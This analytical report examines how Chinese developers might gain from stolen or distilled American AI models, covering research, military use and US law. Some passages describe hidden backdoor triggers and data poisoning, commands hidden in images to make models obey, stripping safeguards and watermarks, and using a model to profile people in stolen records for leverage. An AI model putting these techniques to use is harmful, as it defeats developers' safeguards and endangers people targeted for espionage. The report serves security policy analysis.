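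A newer example is the open-weight model Olmo 3. Epoch AI reports that it outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its training included distillation, so better training methods don't explain all of the improvement.

Judging by their models, American companies probably don't have a 1.5-year lead in methods for China to steal. China's best models trail the best American ones by roughly four to nine months. If better methods explained this entire lag, stealing all of them would help as much as having 1.4 to 2.3 times the computing power. That would be valuable, but it would not make up for a fivefold shortage of computing power. American companies may be further ahead in methods they haven't yet used in a released model, which would increase the potential gain.

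The lead in methods could also be smaller than the lag in models. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. With a threefold gain from better methods, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, so a model six months behind the frontier has about a quarter of the leader's effective compute. A fivefold shortage of chips would be enough to explain that gap even if the methods were the same.

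This comparison is crude because a country's total number of chips doesn't show how many a company used to train one model, and because answers copied from American models may have helped Chinese developers close part of the gap. Still, American companies may owe much of their lead to their chips, which a thief can't get by copying files.

**Research records** might be worth more than the methods in a finished model. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. Suppose a company uses two-thirds of its computing power for experiments and one-third for its final training run. If stolen records of failed experiments let it skip half of its own experiments, it could double the computing power for the final run.

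Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu spend more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can copy published ideas. Stolen internal records might help more than published papers, which rarely describe everything that failed. But the thief would still need to repeat some experiments to check that the results held for its own chips and data.

### Could a thief put the research to use?

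The strongest reason to doubt that stolen research would help is tacit knowledge, the experience that engineers haven't written down. Lohn gives the example of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to make advanced chips, which are hard to build even with stolen designs and take decades of experience to keep running. Training a large model also involves many faults that engineers can't predict from any recipe. Huawei's engineers couldn't make DeepSeek's training run succeed on Huawei's own Ascend chips.

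Lohn thinks this protection is weakening. Companies are writing down more of how they work so that AI agents can use it, which turns experience into files that a hacker can copy. AI developers use such agents heavily, so this probably applies to them as much as to other companies. Employees who move to a new company also bring experience that was never written down.

Chinese companies are well placed to use what they obtain. They have engineers who already train models close to the frontier, and China has around two to three million H100-equivalents of computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a thief needs these resources. A criminal group would gain much less from the same files.

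Having fewer chips than the model's owner would still limit a thief's gains from stolen research. Epoch AI notes that some innovations, including the transformer architecture, save proportionally more computing power in larger training runs. A method that gives an American company a threefold gain in efficiency might give a smaller Chinese company only a twofold gain. A new training run can also take about three months, during which the owner keeps improving its models.

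Many secrets don't last long enough for a theft to matter much, as the quick spread of reasoning models showed. If a company would have discovered a method on its own six months later, stealing it saves only six months and the cost of the research. The thief would gain more from a method that leaves no visible trace in the model, since competitors wouldn't know to look for it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say an insight may give its owner an advantage for anywhere from weeks to years.

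Chinese companies also invent methods that American ones want. For V4, DeepSeek developed a program called MegaMoE that lets chips keep calculating while they exchange data. DeepSeek puts the theoretical speedup at up to 1.92 times. Shan and colleagues report that engineers used this approach, along with other tuning, to triple V4's output on Nvidia's B300 chips in less than a week. A company that can do this needs fewer American secrets, but its engineers would also know how to use any they obtained.

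## How could stolen models and data be combined with Chinese AI systems?

A Chinese developer that obtained a stolen model could combine it with its own model and data. The developer could use the stolen model to train its own, give the stolen model the hardest tasks, or train the stolen model further on Chinese data. These methods are public, and Chinese companies have allegedly used some of them with American models they accessed through accounts, though no publicly known case involves stolen weights.

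### A stolen model as teacher

A thief who had the weights could use the stolen model to correct a Chinese model's own attempts token by token, which a paying customer of Claude or GPT can't do. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* calls this "take and transfer". It warns that Chinese developers could distil a stolen, unreleased model into smaller, cheaper ones, and so get around American chip controls.

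The thief would have to supply the computing power, but not much. The hypothetical model with one trillion parameters would generate about 2,200 tokens per second on 13 of Huawei's 950DT chips. A hundred copies, on 1,300 chips, could generate 6.4 billion tokens in about eight hours, which is Epoch AI's larger estimate of the size of the entire fine-tuning set for DeepSeek's R1. In six to 17 days, the same chips could generate as much text as MiniMax allegedly collected from Claude.

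Grading takes a lot of computing power even though each score is short, because the stolen model has to read every attempt and reinforcement learning produces enormous numbers of them. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, so at least one company apparently found it worthwhile to do this through an account.

Using the stolen model to teach a Chinese model also leaves less evidence than running the stolen model in a product. The thief could delete the stolen file afterwards, and the Chinese model would keep what it had learned.

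### Sharing the work between two models

The thief could also save the stolen model for hard tasks. CNAS describes commercial services, such as OpenRouter, that send each request to whichever model offers the best price or performance. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did something similar when they passed some of their customers' requests to Claude.

In one simple arrangement, the domestic model tries every task first, and the stolen model takes over only when a test shows that the answer is wrong. The average cost of a task is then

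cost = d + f · s

where *d* is the cost of a domestic attempt, *s* is the cost of a stolen-model attempt and *f* is the share of tasks that the domestic model fails. Suppose a domestic attempt costs a tenth as much and fails a fifth of the time. The average cost is 0.1 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.3, so the same chips could handle about three times as many tasks as the stolen model alone.

This works best for programming, where software can run the tests. If nobody can check an answer easily, the domestic model's confident mistakes go undetected. A public service would also be risky, because every answer from the stolen model gives the model's owner a chance to recognise it.

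### Teaching the stolen model Chinese material

The thief could also keep the stolen model and fine-tune it on Chinese laws, factory records or software that its American developer never had. This preserves more of the model's ability than distilling it into a smaller one, though too much new training can damage existing skills. Training only a small set of additional weights would reduce the cost. If the documents change often, the thief could give the model a search tool instead of training it on them.

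Chinese developers already combine their own AI systems with American models that anyone may download. In January 2025, DeepSeek released two of Meta's Llama models that it had fine-tuned on answers from its own R1 model. A stolen model would be harder to work with because no published manual explains its design. The thief also probably couldn't release the resulting model.

### Why not merge the weights?

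Averaging the weights of a stolen model and an unrelated Chinese one would almost certainly produce nonsense. The two models probably differ in the number and size of their layers, so many weights in one have no counterpart in the other. Averaging would fail even if the models had the same shape, because chance largely determines which part of a network learns which job.

Suppose model A has two units. The first reads input *x* and adds 3*x* to the output, and the second reads input *y* and subtracts 2*y*. Model B has the same units in the opposite order, so it gives the same answers. If the two models' weights are averaged, each unit reads half of *x* plus half of *y* and multiplies the result by 0.5, the average of 3 and −2.

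| Input | Model A | Model B | Averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| x = 0, y = 1 | −2 | −2 | 0.5 |

The averaged model no longer distinguishes between the two inputs. Researchers can sometimes avoid this in small networks by reordering the units before averaging, but models from different companies differ in more than the order of their units.

Merging often works for two versions of the same model, because both start from the same weights and their units mostly keep the same functions. Hobbyists merge open-weight models this way. A thief could train one copy of a stolen model on programming and another on Chinese documents, then average their weights.

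Better tools may eventually allow more ways of combining models. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a November report that Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model small enough to run on a laptop, can interpret and modify raw model weights. This is still far short of joining two frontier models.

### How do the gains spread?

Once one Chinese company has built an American model's skills into its own model, its rivals may be able to get them for free. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that make highly capable systems and release them with open weights. Others can download such a model, run it on their own chips and train on its answers. They don't need false accounts and have no agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI to break. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation, and Hu and colleagues used R1's answers to teach one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

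If Moonshot copies Claude through an account, it sees only text. A second company that downloads the resulting Kimi model gets better access, because it can read the probability of every token. But it can learn only the Claude abilities that survived the first copying. The models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored lower than R1, and a model distilled from one of them would probably score lower still, unless its developer added good training of its own.

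American companies can't easily undo this. Blocking Moonshot's accounts wouldn't affect the copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded. American developers can learn from those copies too, so the United States also gets some of the benefit.

A spy service could use the same route to hide a theft. It could give a Chinese company a large set of worked answers without revealing which model produced them. The company might then release a better model in good faith. This scenario is hypothetical, but outsiders would find it hard to detect.

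### What could a model do with stolen records?

American officials also blame China for stealing huge collections of personal data. Lohn cites government staff records taken from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and data on about half of all Americans taken from the credit agency Equifax. In a 2020 speech at the Hudson Institute, Wray said the Chinese military was behind the Equifax theft. The OPM files include background-check forms, which ask about relatives, foreign contacts and debts.

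The Sociable reports Senate testimony by William Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He said China's intelligence services could look up the habits, tastes and weak points of a large share of Americans. The article also lists thefts from the health insurer Anthem, United Airlines and the hotel chain Marriott.

Suppose an intelligence officer is looking for a weapons engineer with money trouble. A language model could help in three steps:

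1. It reads the files, including scanned forms and free text, and puts names, dates, employers and debts into one format.
2. It decides which entries describe the same person. A Katherine Lee in a personnel file and a K. Lee-Moran in a credit file may share a birth date and an old address.
3. It turns the officer's question into a database search and explains why each person on the resulting list fits.

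Ordinary software has long matched exact names and dates. A language model is mainly useful for reading free text and identifying near matches. A free Chinese model can probably do both well enough, so a stolen frontier model would add little here. The work also takes little computing. If the invented model wrote a 100-token summary of each of 150 million people, a hundred copies would finish the writing in about 19 hours, plus the time to read the files.

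Mistakes would be a bigger problem. If the model matched 1% of those people wrongly, the database would contain 1.5 million false links. The data is also about a decade old, so some debts and addresses would be out of date, unlike birth dates and parents.

FBI Director Wray said in July 2023 that China had stolen data "that's perfect for training machine learning models", according to CyberScoop's *Top FBI officials warn of ‘unparalleled’ threat from China and AI*. He said China was "in position to close the cycle" by using the results of its hacking to strengthen further hacking.

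Wray gave no example of this happening. "Perfect" seems too strong for much of the data, because millions of credit records would teach a model little about programming or reasoning. Stolen source code and technical documents would make better training material, while personal records are more useful in a searchable database. No public evidence shows that China has used the OPM or Equifax records with a language model. Lohn says the wider danger of AI boosting Chinese intrusions is so far "more hypothetical than realized".

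Company know-how may become the more valuable target. Lohn notes that companies now write down more of what only their staff used to know, so that AI agents can use it. A thief who copied an agent's instructions from a chip factory could load them into a Chinese model, then ask it why a machine keeps failing. The answer might be wrong for a different factory, but an engineer could question the model, which isn't possible with a stolen blueprint.

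Lohn also warns about "memory palaces", open-source systems that record a person's conversations with AI word for word and organise them into linked "rooms". Some of these conversations include things that people would once have told only a spouse or a therapist, which a spy could use for blackmail. The files are also already sorted for a model to search.

### Could a stolen model speed up Chinese AI research?

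The most ambitious use of a stolen model would be to help build its successors. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind. Chinese spies consider stealing a model called Agent-1, which would raise China's research speed by nearly 50%, but decide to wait. In February 2027 they steal the more capable Agent-2, using an insider's credentials to copy it in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours.

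Dean (2025), one of the co-authors, set out the assumptions behind the theft in a supplement, *Security Forecast*. He expected about 2,000 OpenBrain employees to have access to important secrets by December 2026, and assumed that 1% of them, or 20 people, would be leaking information to China. He started from a rate of 0.5% in 2024, roughly the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. He also expected the American government to discover the theft within a month.

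Dean drew on polls at AI security workshops. In one, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most people do. Another poll, on the chance of spies in a government AI project, had only about ten participants.

Dean's forecast also estimates how much AI speeds up each company's research. A figure of 2 means methods improve twice as fast as they would without AI.

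| | December 2025 | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 1.3 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent | 1.15 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| OpenBrain's advantage | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.25 times | 2.5 times | 5 times |

Even in this scenario, the theft keeps DeepCent close for only a few months. OpenBrain soon has better models than the stolen one and far more chips to run them on.

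### How does the forecast compare with late 2026?

Dean's date for the theft has not arrived, so his central prediction can't be tested yet. His assumption that China would be about six months behind has held up well. *AI 2027* predicted that China would begin merging its AI companies' research in mid-2026 and give DeepCent almost half of the country's AI computing power. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot still run separate businesses, and a stolen model would probably reach a company with far fewer chips than DeepCent had.

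In the United States, AI already does a good deal of AI research. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

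Members of the *AI 2027* team have changed their minds about their scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on what they could measure was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. But in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule.

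That figure covers all progress, while Dean's covers only methods. *AI 2027* attributes about half of normal progress to better methods and half to more computing power. If so, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up means methods are improving about 2.4 times as fast as normal, somewhat above Dean's figure of 2 for December 2026. No comparable measurement exists for a Chinese company. According to CNAS, MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training, but that doesn't show how much time the model saved.

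A thief's gains would depend on chips as well as the model, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

research speed = √(labour × experiment computing)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Chinese company's own AI multiplies its researchers' work by four and a stolen model would multiply it by nine. With the same computing power for experiments, the company's research would go √(9/4), or 1.5, times as fast as before. That happens to be close to the gain *AI 2027* gives for stealing Agent-1. But if running the stolen model took half the chips the company had been using for experiments, its research would go only √(4.5/4), or about 1.06, times as fast as before. An owner of the model with five times as much computing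 power for experiments and the same AI help would still move √5, or about 2.2, times as fast as a thief that kept all its chips for experiments.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says more computing power for experiments is a likely cause. If he is right, a stolen model would bring only part of that acceleration to China.

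### What are the risks for the thief?

A stolen model could contain a hidden trigger, a word or situation that makes it misbehave. Mahmood fears that China will plant such triggers in American models, but a Chinese thief has reason to fear that a stolen American model already contains one. In the research he cites, planting a trigger in a large model took no more documents than planting one in a small model. Some attempts to remove triggers only hid them better. In 2023, Bryan Vorndran of the FBI said that sophisticated attacks like this were still found mostly in research papers. In 2025, a Western researcher planted a trigger in DeepSeek's R1 by changing online text that he guessed AI companies would collect for training.

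An American developer would probably not plant a dangerous trigger in its main model, because its own customers use the same weights. The thief couldn't be sure of that, though, and the model might behave badly even without sabotage. Lohn cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that a DeepSeek model wrote code with more security flaws when told it was working for Tibetans or Uyghurs. Whatever the cause, a Chinese agency would have to consider that an American model might behave differently when told it was working for Beijing.

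A developer that suspects distillation can mix false material into its model's replies, as the routine in Claude Code's leaked source was apparently meant to do. This mainly threatens companies that copy a model by querying it through accounts. Someone with the weights would avoid it, because the false material is usually added by software around the model. But if a copier missed the false material and then released an open-weight model trained on it, other Chinese companies that built on that model could pick up the same errors.

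Engineers who built their tools around a stolen model would also come to depend on a foreign design, and would have to steal the next version or learn to develop the stolen one themselves. The American company couldn't cut off their access to the copy, though, which removes one of Beijing's usual worries about foreign technology. A model offered to the public would also need further training, because China's rules for AI developers reflect the party's concern about the views expressed in a model's output.

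A second theft might be much harder. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders delay stealing a model because they expect to get only one chance. After they take Agent-2, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent.

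## Have copied capabilities reached China's military and police?

Chinese military and security bodies use models from companies accused of copying American AI, and some military researchers have trained small models on answers from American models. Nobody has shown publicly how much this copying has improved these bodies' work.

The full claim has four links:

1. A Chinese developer copied an American model.
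2. Its own model became better as a result.
3. The military or police use that Chinese model.
4. The improvement matters for what they use it for.

The evidence for the first link is fairly strong for several companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI accuse them based on separate records. The second link is likely, but the size of the gain is unknown. The whole claim is less certain than any one link because it requires all four. If each link were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four hold would be about 41%.

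The version of a model that the military or police use must also be the version that gained the copied capabilities. The NSA, CISA and FBI date Alibaba's copying to late 2025, and Anthropic's figures for Alibaba begin in April 2026. A police force that installed one of Alibaba's Qwen models in early 2025 would have gained nothing from that copying.

Military researchers can shorten the chain by training their own models on an American model's answers.

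### What did the Jamestown review find?

Analyst Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, looked for such cases in more than 60 Chinese papers published between 2024 and 2026, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. Reuters checked the papers and found about two dozen more military-linked cases. It reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) that the researchers used outputs from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

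*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes studies by military, police and defence-linked institutions. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces, and the People's Armed Police is a paramilitary force.

| Researchers | American model Cheung names | What they did, by his account |
|---|---|---|
| Xidian University, with a People's Armed Police counterterrorism laboratory | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | Collected eight answers to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand and used them for distillation |
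| A PLA unit, possibly in the Rocket Force | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | Trained small models to summarise computer code |
| North University of China, which grew out of the arms industry | Claude | Trained a text classifier and proposed it for monitoring social media |
| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | GPT-4o and two versions of Claude | Hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships to see if the models would obey |
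| PLA Cyberspace Force and PLA Information Engineering University | None | Studied how to remove watermarks from a student model without losing what it had learned |
| Two PLA universities and an undisclosed PLA unit | None | Built a stand-in model by distillation, then attacked it |
| PLA Army Engineering University | None | Surveyed ways around models' safeguards |
| China Electronics Technology Group (state-owned), smart city institute | None | Shrank large security models to run inside street cameras |

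Only the first three used an American model as a teacher. The Nanjing researchers instead tested American models for a weakness.

The code summaries are the best example of copying that worked. The PLA unit found no significant difference between its small models' summaries and GPT-3.5's in accuracy, completeness or concision. A small model can also run on a military network without sending secret code to an American company. But GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and by the time the paper came out in 2025, anyone could download much better models, including Chinese ones. The unit therefore probably gained convenience more than an ability it would otherwise have lacked.

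The classifier trained on Claude could help censors sort posts. Its developers only proposed that use, though, and software has classified text for decades.

Cheung points out that Chinese journals often take one or two years to publish a study, so these papers mostly describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024. Newer work, especially any that the military keeps secret, could be much more advanced.

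Some of the papers don't support his claims about them. He presents "A Knowledge Distillation-Based Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning", from the University of Science and Technology of China, as an attempt to escape detection while distilling a model, but it describes a way to tamper with a shared model, not a way to copy Claude or GPT through an account. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model by sending in updates instead of their data. A dishonest participant can plant a hidden trigger in that model, and the paper uses distillation to make the tampered update look normal.

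Cheung also says that the team with the stand-in model wanted to develop tools for adversarial distillation. The title of that paper, "Black-box attack method based on improved knowledge distillation", suggests instead that the team used distillation to prepare an attack. He says another institute of China Electronics Technology Group built tools for collecting intelligence and tracing cyberattacks, but the paper he cites is a survey of how people use language models for such work.

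Three of his endnotes are in the wrong places. The notes for the hidden commands, the watermarks and the Claude classifier each lead to one of the other two papers, but readers can use the titles to find the right one.

The camera software is a weak example of American AI reaching the police. Cheung says most of the public-security research seems to use Chinese teacher models. He adds that many of those teachers were partly distilled from Western models, but he relies on the study by Lee and colleagues, in which models got their own names wrong. Text answers from Claude would also do little to help a camera recognise faces in poor light.

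### Which Chinese models do the military and police use?

SCSP finds documented state use and research involving DeepSeek and Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. But in Anthropic's February disclosure, MiniMax and Moonshot had by far the larger copying campaigns, and Lambert didn't expect DeepSeek's to have much effect on its next model because it was so small. Evidence that MiniMax copied Claude is therefore of little use in determining what the Chinese police use.

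SCSP notes that government bodies mostly adopted these models in 2025 and 2026, after DeepSeek released R1. That timing means copied capabilities could have reached the state. But SCSP also says its diagram of the route from an American model to a Chinese state system is not "a traced chain for every model".

In the most specific military example, CNAS reports that PLA Unit 61716, which is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on an AI system powered by DeepSeek. CNAS also says that China's security apparatus has adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers for military modernisation and mass surveillance.

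The work with Unit 61716 is good evidence for the third link because it connects a named unit to a named developer's model. It doesn't show that the unit deployed the system, or that the system depended on anything DeepSeek had copied. A psychological warfare unit might want a model to write posts in the voices of many invented people, which language models could already do before any of the alleged campaigns.

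DeepSeek may not have had to help the military use its models, because a unit or its contractor can download the open weights. Military use is therefore poor evidence that the company cooperated with the army.

Some Chinese weapons engineers may be using American models directly, rather than copies of them. The Russian technology site iXBT.com (2026) reports that people in China used Claude to develop electronic-warfare systems and an anti-torpedo system, even though China has powerful models of its own. They may have found Claude better for the job, or they may just have been used to it.

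### What does military-civil fusion add?

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, staff and facilities between the civilian sector and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. Under the policy, universities run joint projects with military laboratories, and private companies can apply to become military suppliers.

The studies in the Jamestown review include work by Xidian University with a police counterterrorism laboratory, and work by Nanjing University of Science and Technology, which belongs to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close military ties. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the satellite-imagery company MizarVision holds a certificate that firms need to supply the PLA, though it is not part of the military.

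A useful capability in a civilian model can reach China's military quite easily, and a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse a military request for it. This makes transfer more plausible than in a country where companies can refuse.

Cheung's stronger claim, that the system "dissolves the boundary" between civilian laboratories and the defence establishment, is overstated, because MizarVision still needs a certificate to supply the PLA. The certificate shows that a company is allowed to supply the PLA, but not what it has supplied.

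The policy also cannot be used to identify which companies help the military, because it covers all of them, including MiniMax and DeepSeek. SCSP looked at what is documented for each company and found a clear difference.

### Where would the gain matter most?

Copied skills would probably help the state most with hacking. Anthropic and the security agencies say the copiers concentrated on reasoning, programming and the use of software tools, which are much the same skills a hacker needs. A copied model may also lack the original's safeguards, and a military user could remove any that were left.

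CNAS warns that more capable Chinese AI would make intrusions faster, harder to detect and easier to scale. It cites the hacking groups Volt Typhoon, which infiltrated American critical infrastructure, and Salt Typhoon, which breached large American telecommunications companies. Both did this before Chinese models were nearly as capable as they are now, so better models would add to an ability China already has.

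Chinese models have since become much better at this work. An American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.AI) could build complete software exploits by itself about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. The committees add that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would take only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

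They also describe an attack in late September and early October 2026, when someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a free Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case suggests that Chinese models are good enough to help with serious intrusions. Because anyone can download the tool and the model, their use doesn't show who the attacker was.

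Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, and the security agencies accuse it of copying GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. If the PLA used Zhipu's newest model for hacking, the third link would hold and the fourth would be quite plausible. It would still be unclear how much of the model's hacking ability came from copying.

### Did Iran use weapons with Chinese AI?

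The claim that in April 2026 Iran used weapons with Chinese AI built on American technology seems to combine several stories from Iran's war with the United States, none of which describes such a weapon.

Iranian forces were using MizarVision's satellite images to improve their targeting, according to American defence intelligence that ABC News cited on 5 April and Army Recognition reported in *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases*. MizarVision's software recognises and labels bases and equipment, so a person can find them in minutes instead of hours. The AI helped people choose targets but did not guide the missiles. MizarVision published its images openly, so Iran didn't need a secret arrangement to see them.

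In an April letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote that some of these pictures had probably come from the European company Airbus, according to the committee's *Airbus Space Likely Provided Satellite Imagery of US Military Assets to China* (2026). To Vima reports that the letter also mentioned imagery from Chinese operators.

IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* reports that the State Department sanctioned MizarVision and two other Chinese companies on 8 May for imagery that the department said had enabled Iranian strikes.

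The Financial Times reported in April that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had acquired a Chinese-built satellite, TEE-01B, in 2024. The Guards used it to watch American bases before and after missile and drone strikes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases in Middle East* (2026). China denied the report.

In December, CNBC reported a connection between American technology and Chang Guang, the Chinese company whose network the satellite belonged to. The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026) reports that the company's researchers had trained an image-analysis model on 16 of Nvidia's A800 chips. CNBC could not tell whether anyone had used this model on the images connected with Iran's attacks, according to Stephen N R's *American chips, Iranian strikes*. Nvidia said it had followed American export rules.

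Even if Iran did use the model, the case would involve American chips rather than copied capabilities, because training a model on Nvidia hardware doesn't give it any of Claude's or GPT's abilities. Sixteen chips are also so few that Chang Guang could probably have used Chinese ones instead.

*Iran relies on Chinese and Russian tech to give drones 'pinpoint accuracy'* (Harding, 2026) attributes the improved accuracy of Iran's missiles and drones to imported satellite-navigation chips, which don't need AI to calculate a position. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Iran's cheap drones "did not have AI capability, as far as we can tell". The Jerusalem Post reports that American investigators believe a Chinese-made shoulder-fired missile probably shot down an F-15E fighter in April, but that account concerns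 an ordinary missile.

American AI does seem to have helped Iran more directly, through Claude itself rather than a Chinese copy. Anthropic's September report says Iranians used Claude to target the US Navy and individual Israelis, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Tehran used Claude to target US Navy, Israeli individuals*. iXBT.com reports that they also used it in developing missiles.

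## Is this copying illegal, and what is being done to stop it?

Stealing an AI developer's secret files is a crime in the United States. Training a model on another model's answers usually breaks the seller's contract, but it is less clear when it breaks the law. Congress has not passed a law aimed at the practice, and the US government has not blacklisted any of the accused developers for it. American companies' defences may be doing more to stop it. People familiar with two Chinese developers say these defences have begun to slow the developers' work.

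### What law covers stolen files?

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Unpublished weights easily fit this definition. Internal designs can fit it too, which is why a jury could convict Linwei Ding of stealing Google's. The Act also covers failed attempts and anyone who knowingly buys stolen secrets. A hacker would also break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against breaking into computers.

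Arresting a thief in China is harder because the United States has no extradition treaty with the country. The FBI could arrest Ding because he lived in California. The Economic Espionage Act can apply to people abroad if part of the crime takes place in the United States, but Just Security warns that indictments against people in China would be difficult to enforce, whichever law prosecutors used.

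### Why is training on answers a harder case?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes people who use a computer without permission or go beyond the access they have. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not broken this law when he looked up a licence plate for money, because he was allowed to use the database. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who misuses Claude by training a rival model on its answers has not broken the CFAA.

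The case under the CFAA is stronger if the customer had no right to use the service. In 2016 a federal appeals court said that breaking a website's terms of use was not enough to violate the CFAA, but that a company had violated it by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. An AI company could make the same argument against someone who copies its model and keeps opening accounts under false names after a ban. The case is clearest when the passwords or access keys were stolen. CNAS describes a lawsuit that Microsoft filed in December 2024 against a reseller of stolen keys to OpenAI's models. The reseller's named operators were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain.

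CNAS also suggests charging copiers with wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to obtain money or property by deception. A 2025 Supreme Court ruling weakened one possible defence, that the copier paid for every answer. The Court held that someone who lies to get a contract can be guilty of fraud without meaning to cause the victim a financial loss. Prosecutors would still have to convince a court that a model's answers count as property.

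Copyright is a weaker basis for a claim. American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, so a model's answers may belong to nobody. Copyright also protects the wording of a text, not the method it describes, so a student model can learn how Claude finds a software bug without copying any protected sentence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms have also given customers whatever rights the company has in the answers, as long as the customers follow the rules.

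Trade-secret law protects only information that its owner keeps secret, and AI developers send their models' answers to anyone who pays. The law also allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made. But taking a very large number of answers might still be illegal. In 2020 a federal appeals court considered a case in which a company's rivals had used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from its public website. The court said that although anyone could look up a single quote, taking enough of them to recreate much of the database could be misappropriation.

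An AI company could make a similar argument about millions of answers, though those answers would not recreate its weights. It would have a better claim over hidden reasoning, such as the text that OpenAI encrypted but that suspected copiers tricked its models into revealing. Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether systematically extracted outputs can be trade secrets at all.

AI companies can still rely on their terms of service, which forbid customers to use a model's answers to build rival models. A company can close the account of a customer who breaks the terms and sue for breach of contract without proving a crime. But to recover damages, it must identify the customer, prove its losses and collect the money, perhaps through a Chinese court. The terms also bind only people who agreed to them.

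| How the copier gets the answers | Likely position under American law |
|---|---|
| Uses stolen keys or payment cards | Probably a crime, whatever the answers are for |
| Opens new accounts under false names after a ban | Breach of contract, and possibly a crime under the CFAA or fraud law |
| Pays through its own account | Breach of contract, but probably not a crime |
| Buys other people's conversations from a reseller | Unclear, since the buyer may have agreed to nothing |
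| Trains on an open-weight model that was itself trained on Claude's answers | Usually lawful if that model's licence allows it |

### Didn't American companies do the same?

American developers trained their own models on books, articles and code, often without asking the owners. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports the charge against Moonshot but also calls questions about who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

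In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but he did not excuse it for building a library of pirated ones. A Chinese company could use the first part of that ruling to argue that learning from text is lawful, whether a person or a model wrote it. That argument would be harder to extend to the false accounts, which are more like the pirated books because the problem in both cases is how the company got the text.

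A legal proposal from China would use compulsory licences, which let someone use protected work without the owner's consent, normally for a fee. Such a licence might protect a Chinese company in a Chinese court, but it wouldn't force Anthropic to answer the company's requests, so the company would still need a way around Anthropic's blocks.

### What has Congress done?

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would direct the government to identify and punish foreign companies that extract American models' capabilities. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April 2026, but it does not appear to have become law by early December. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it. If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce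 it.

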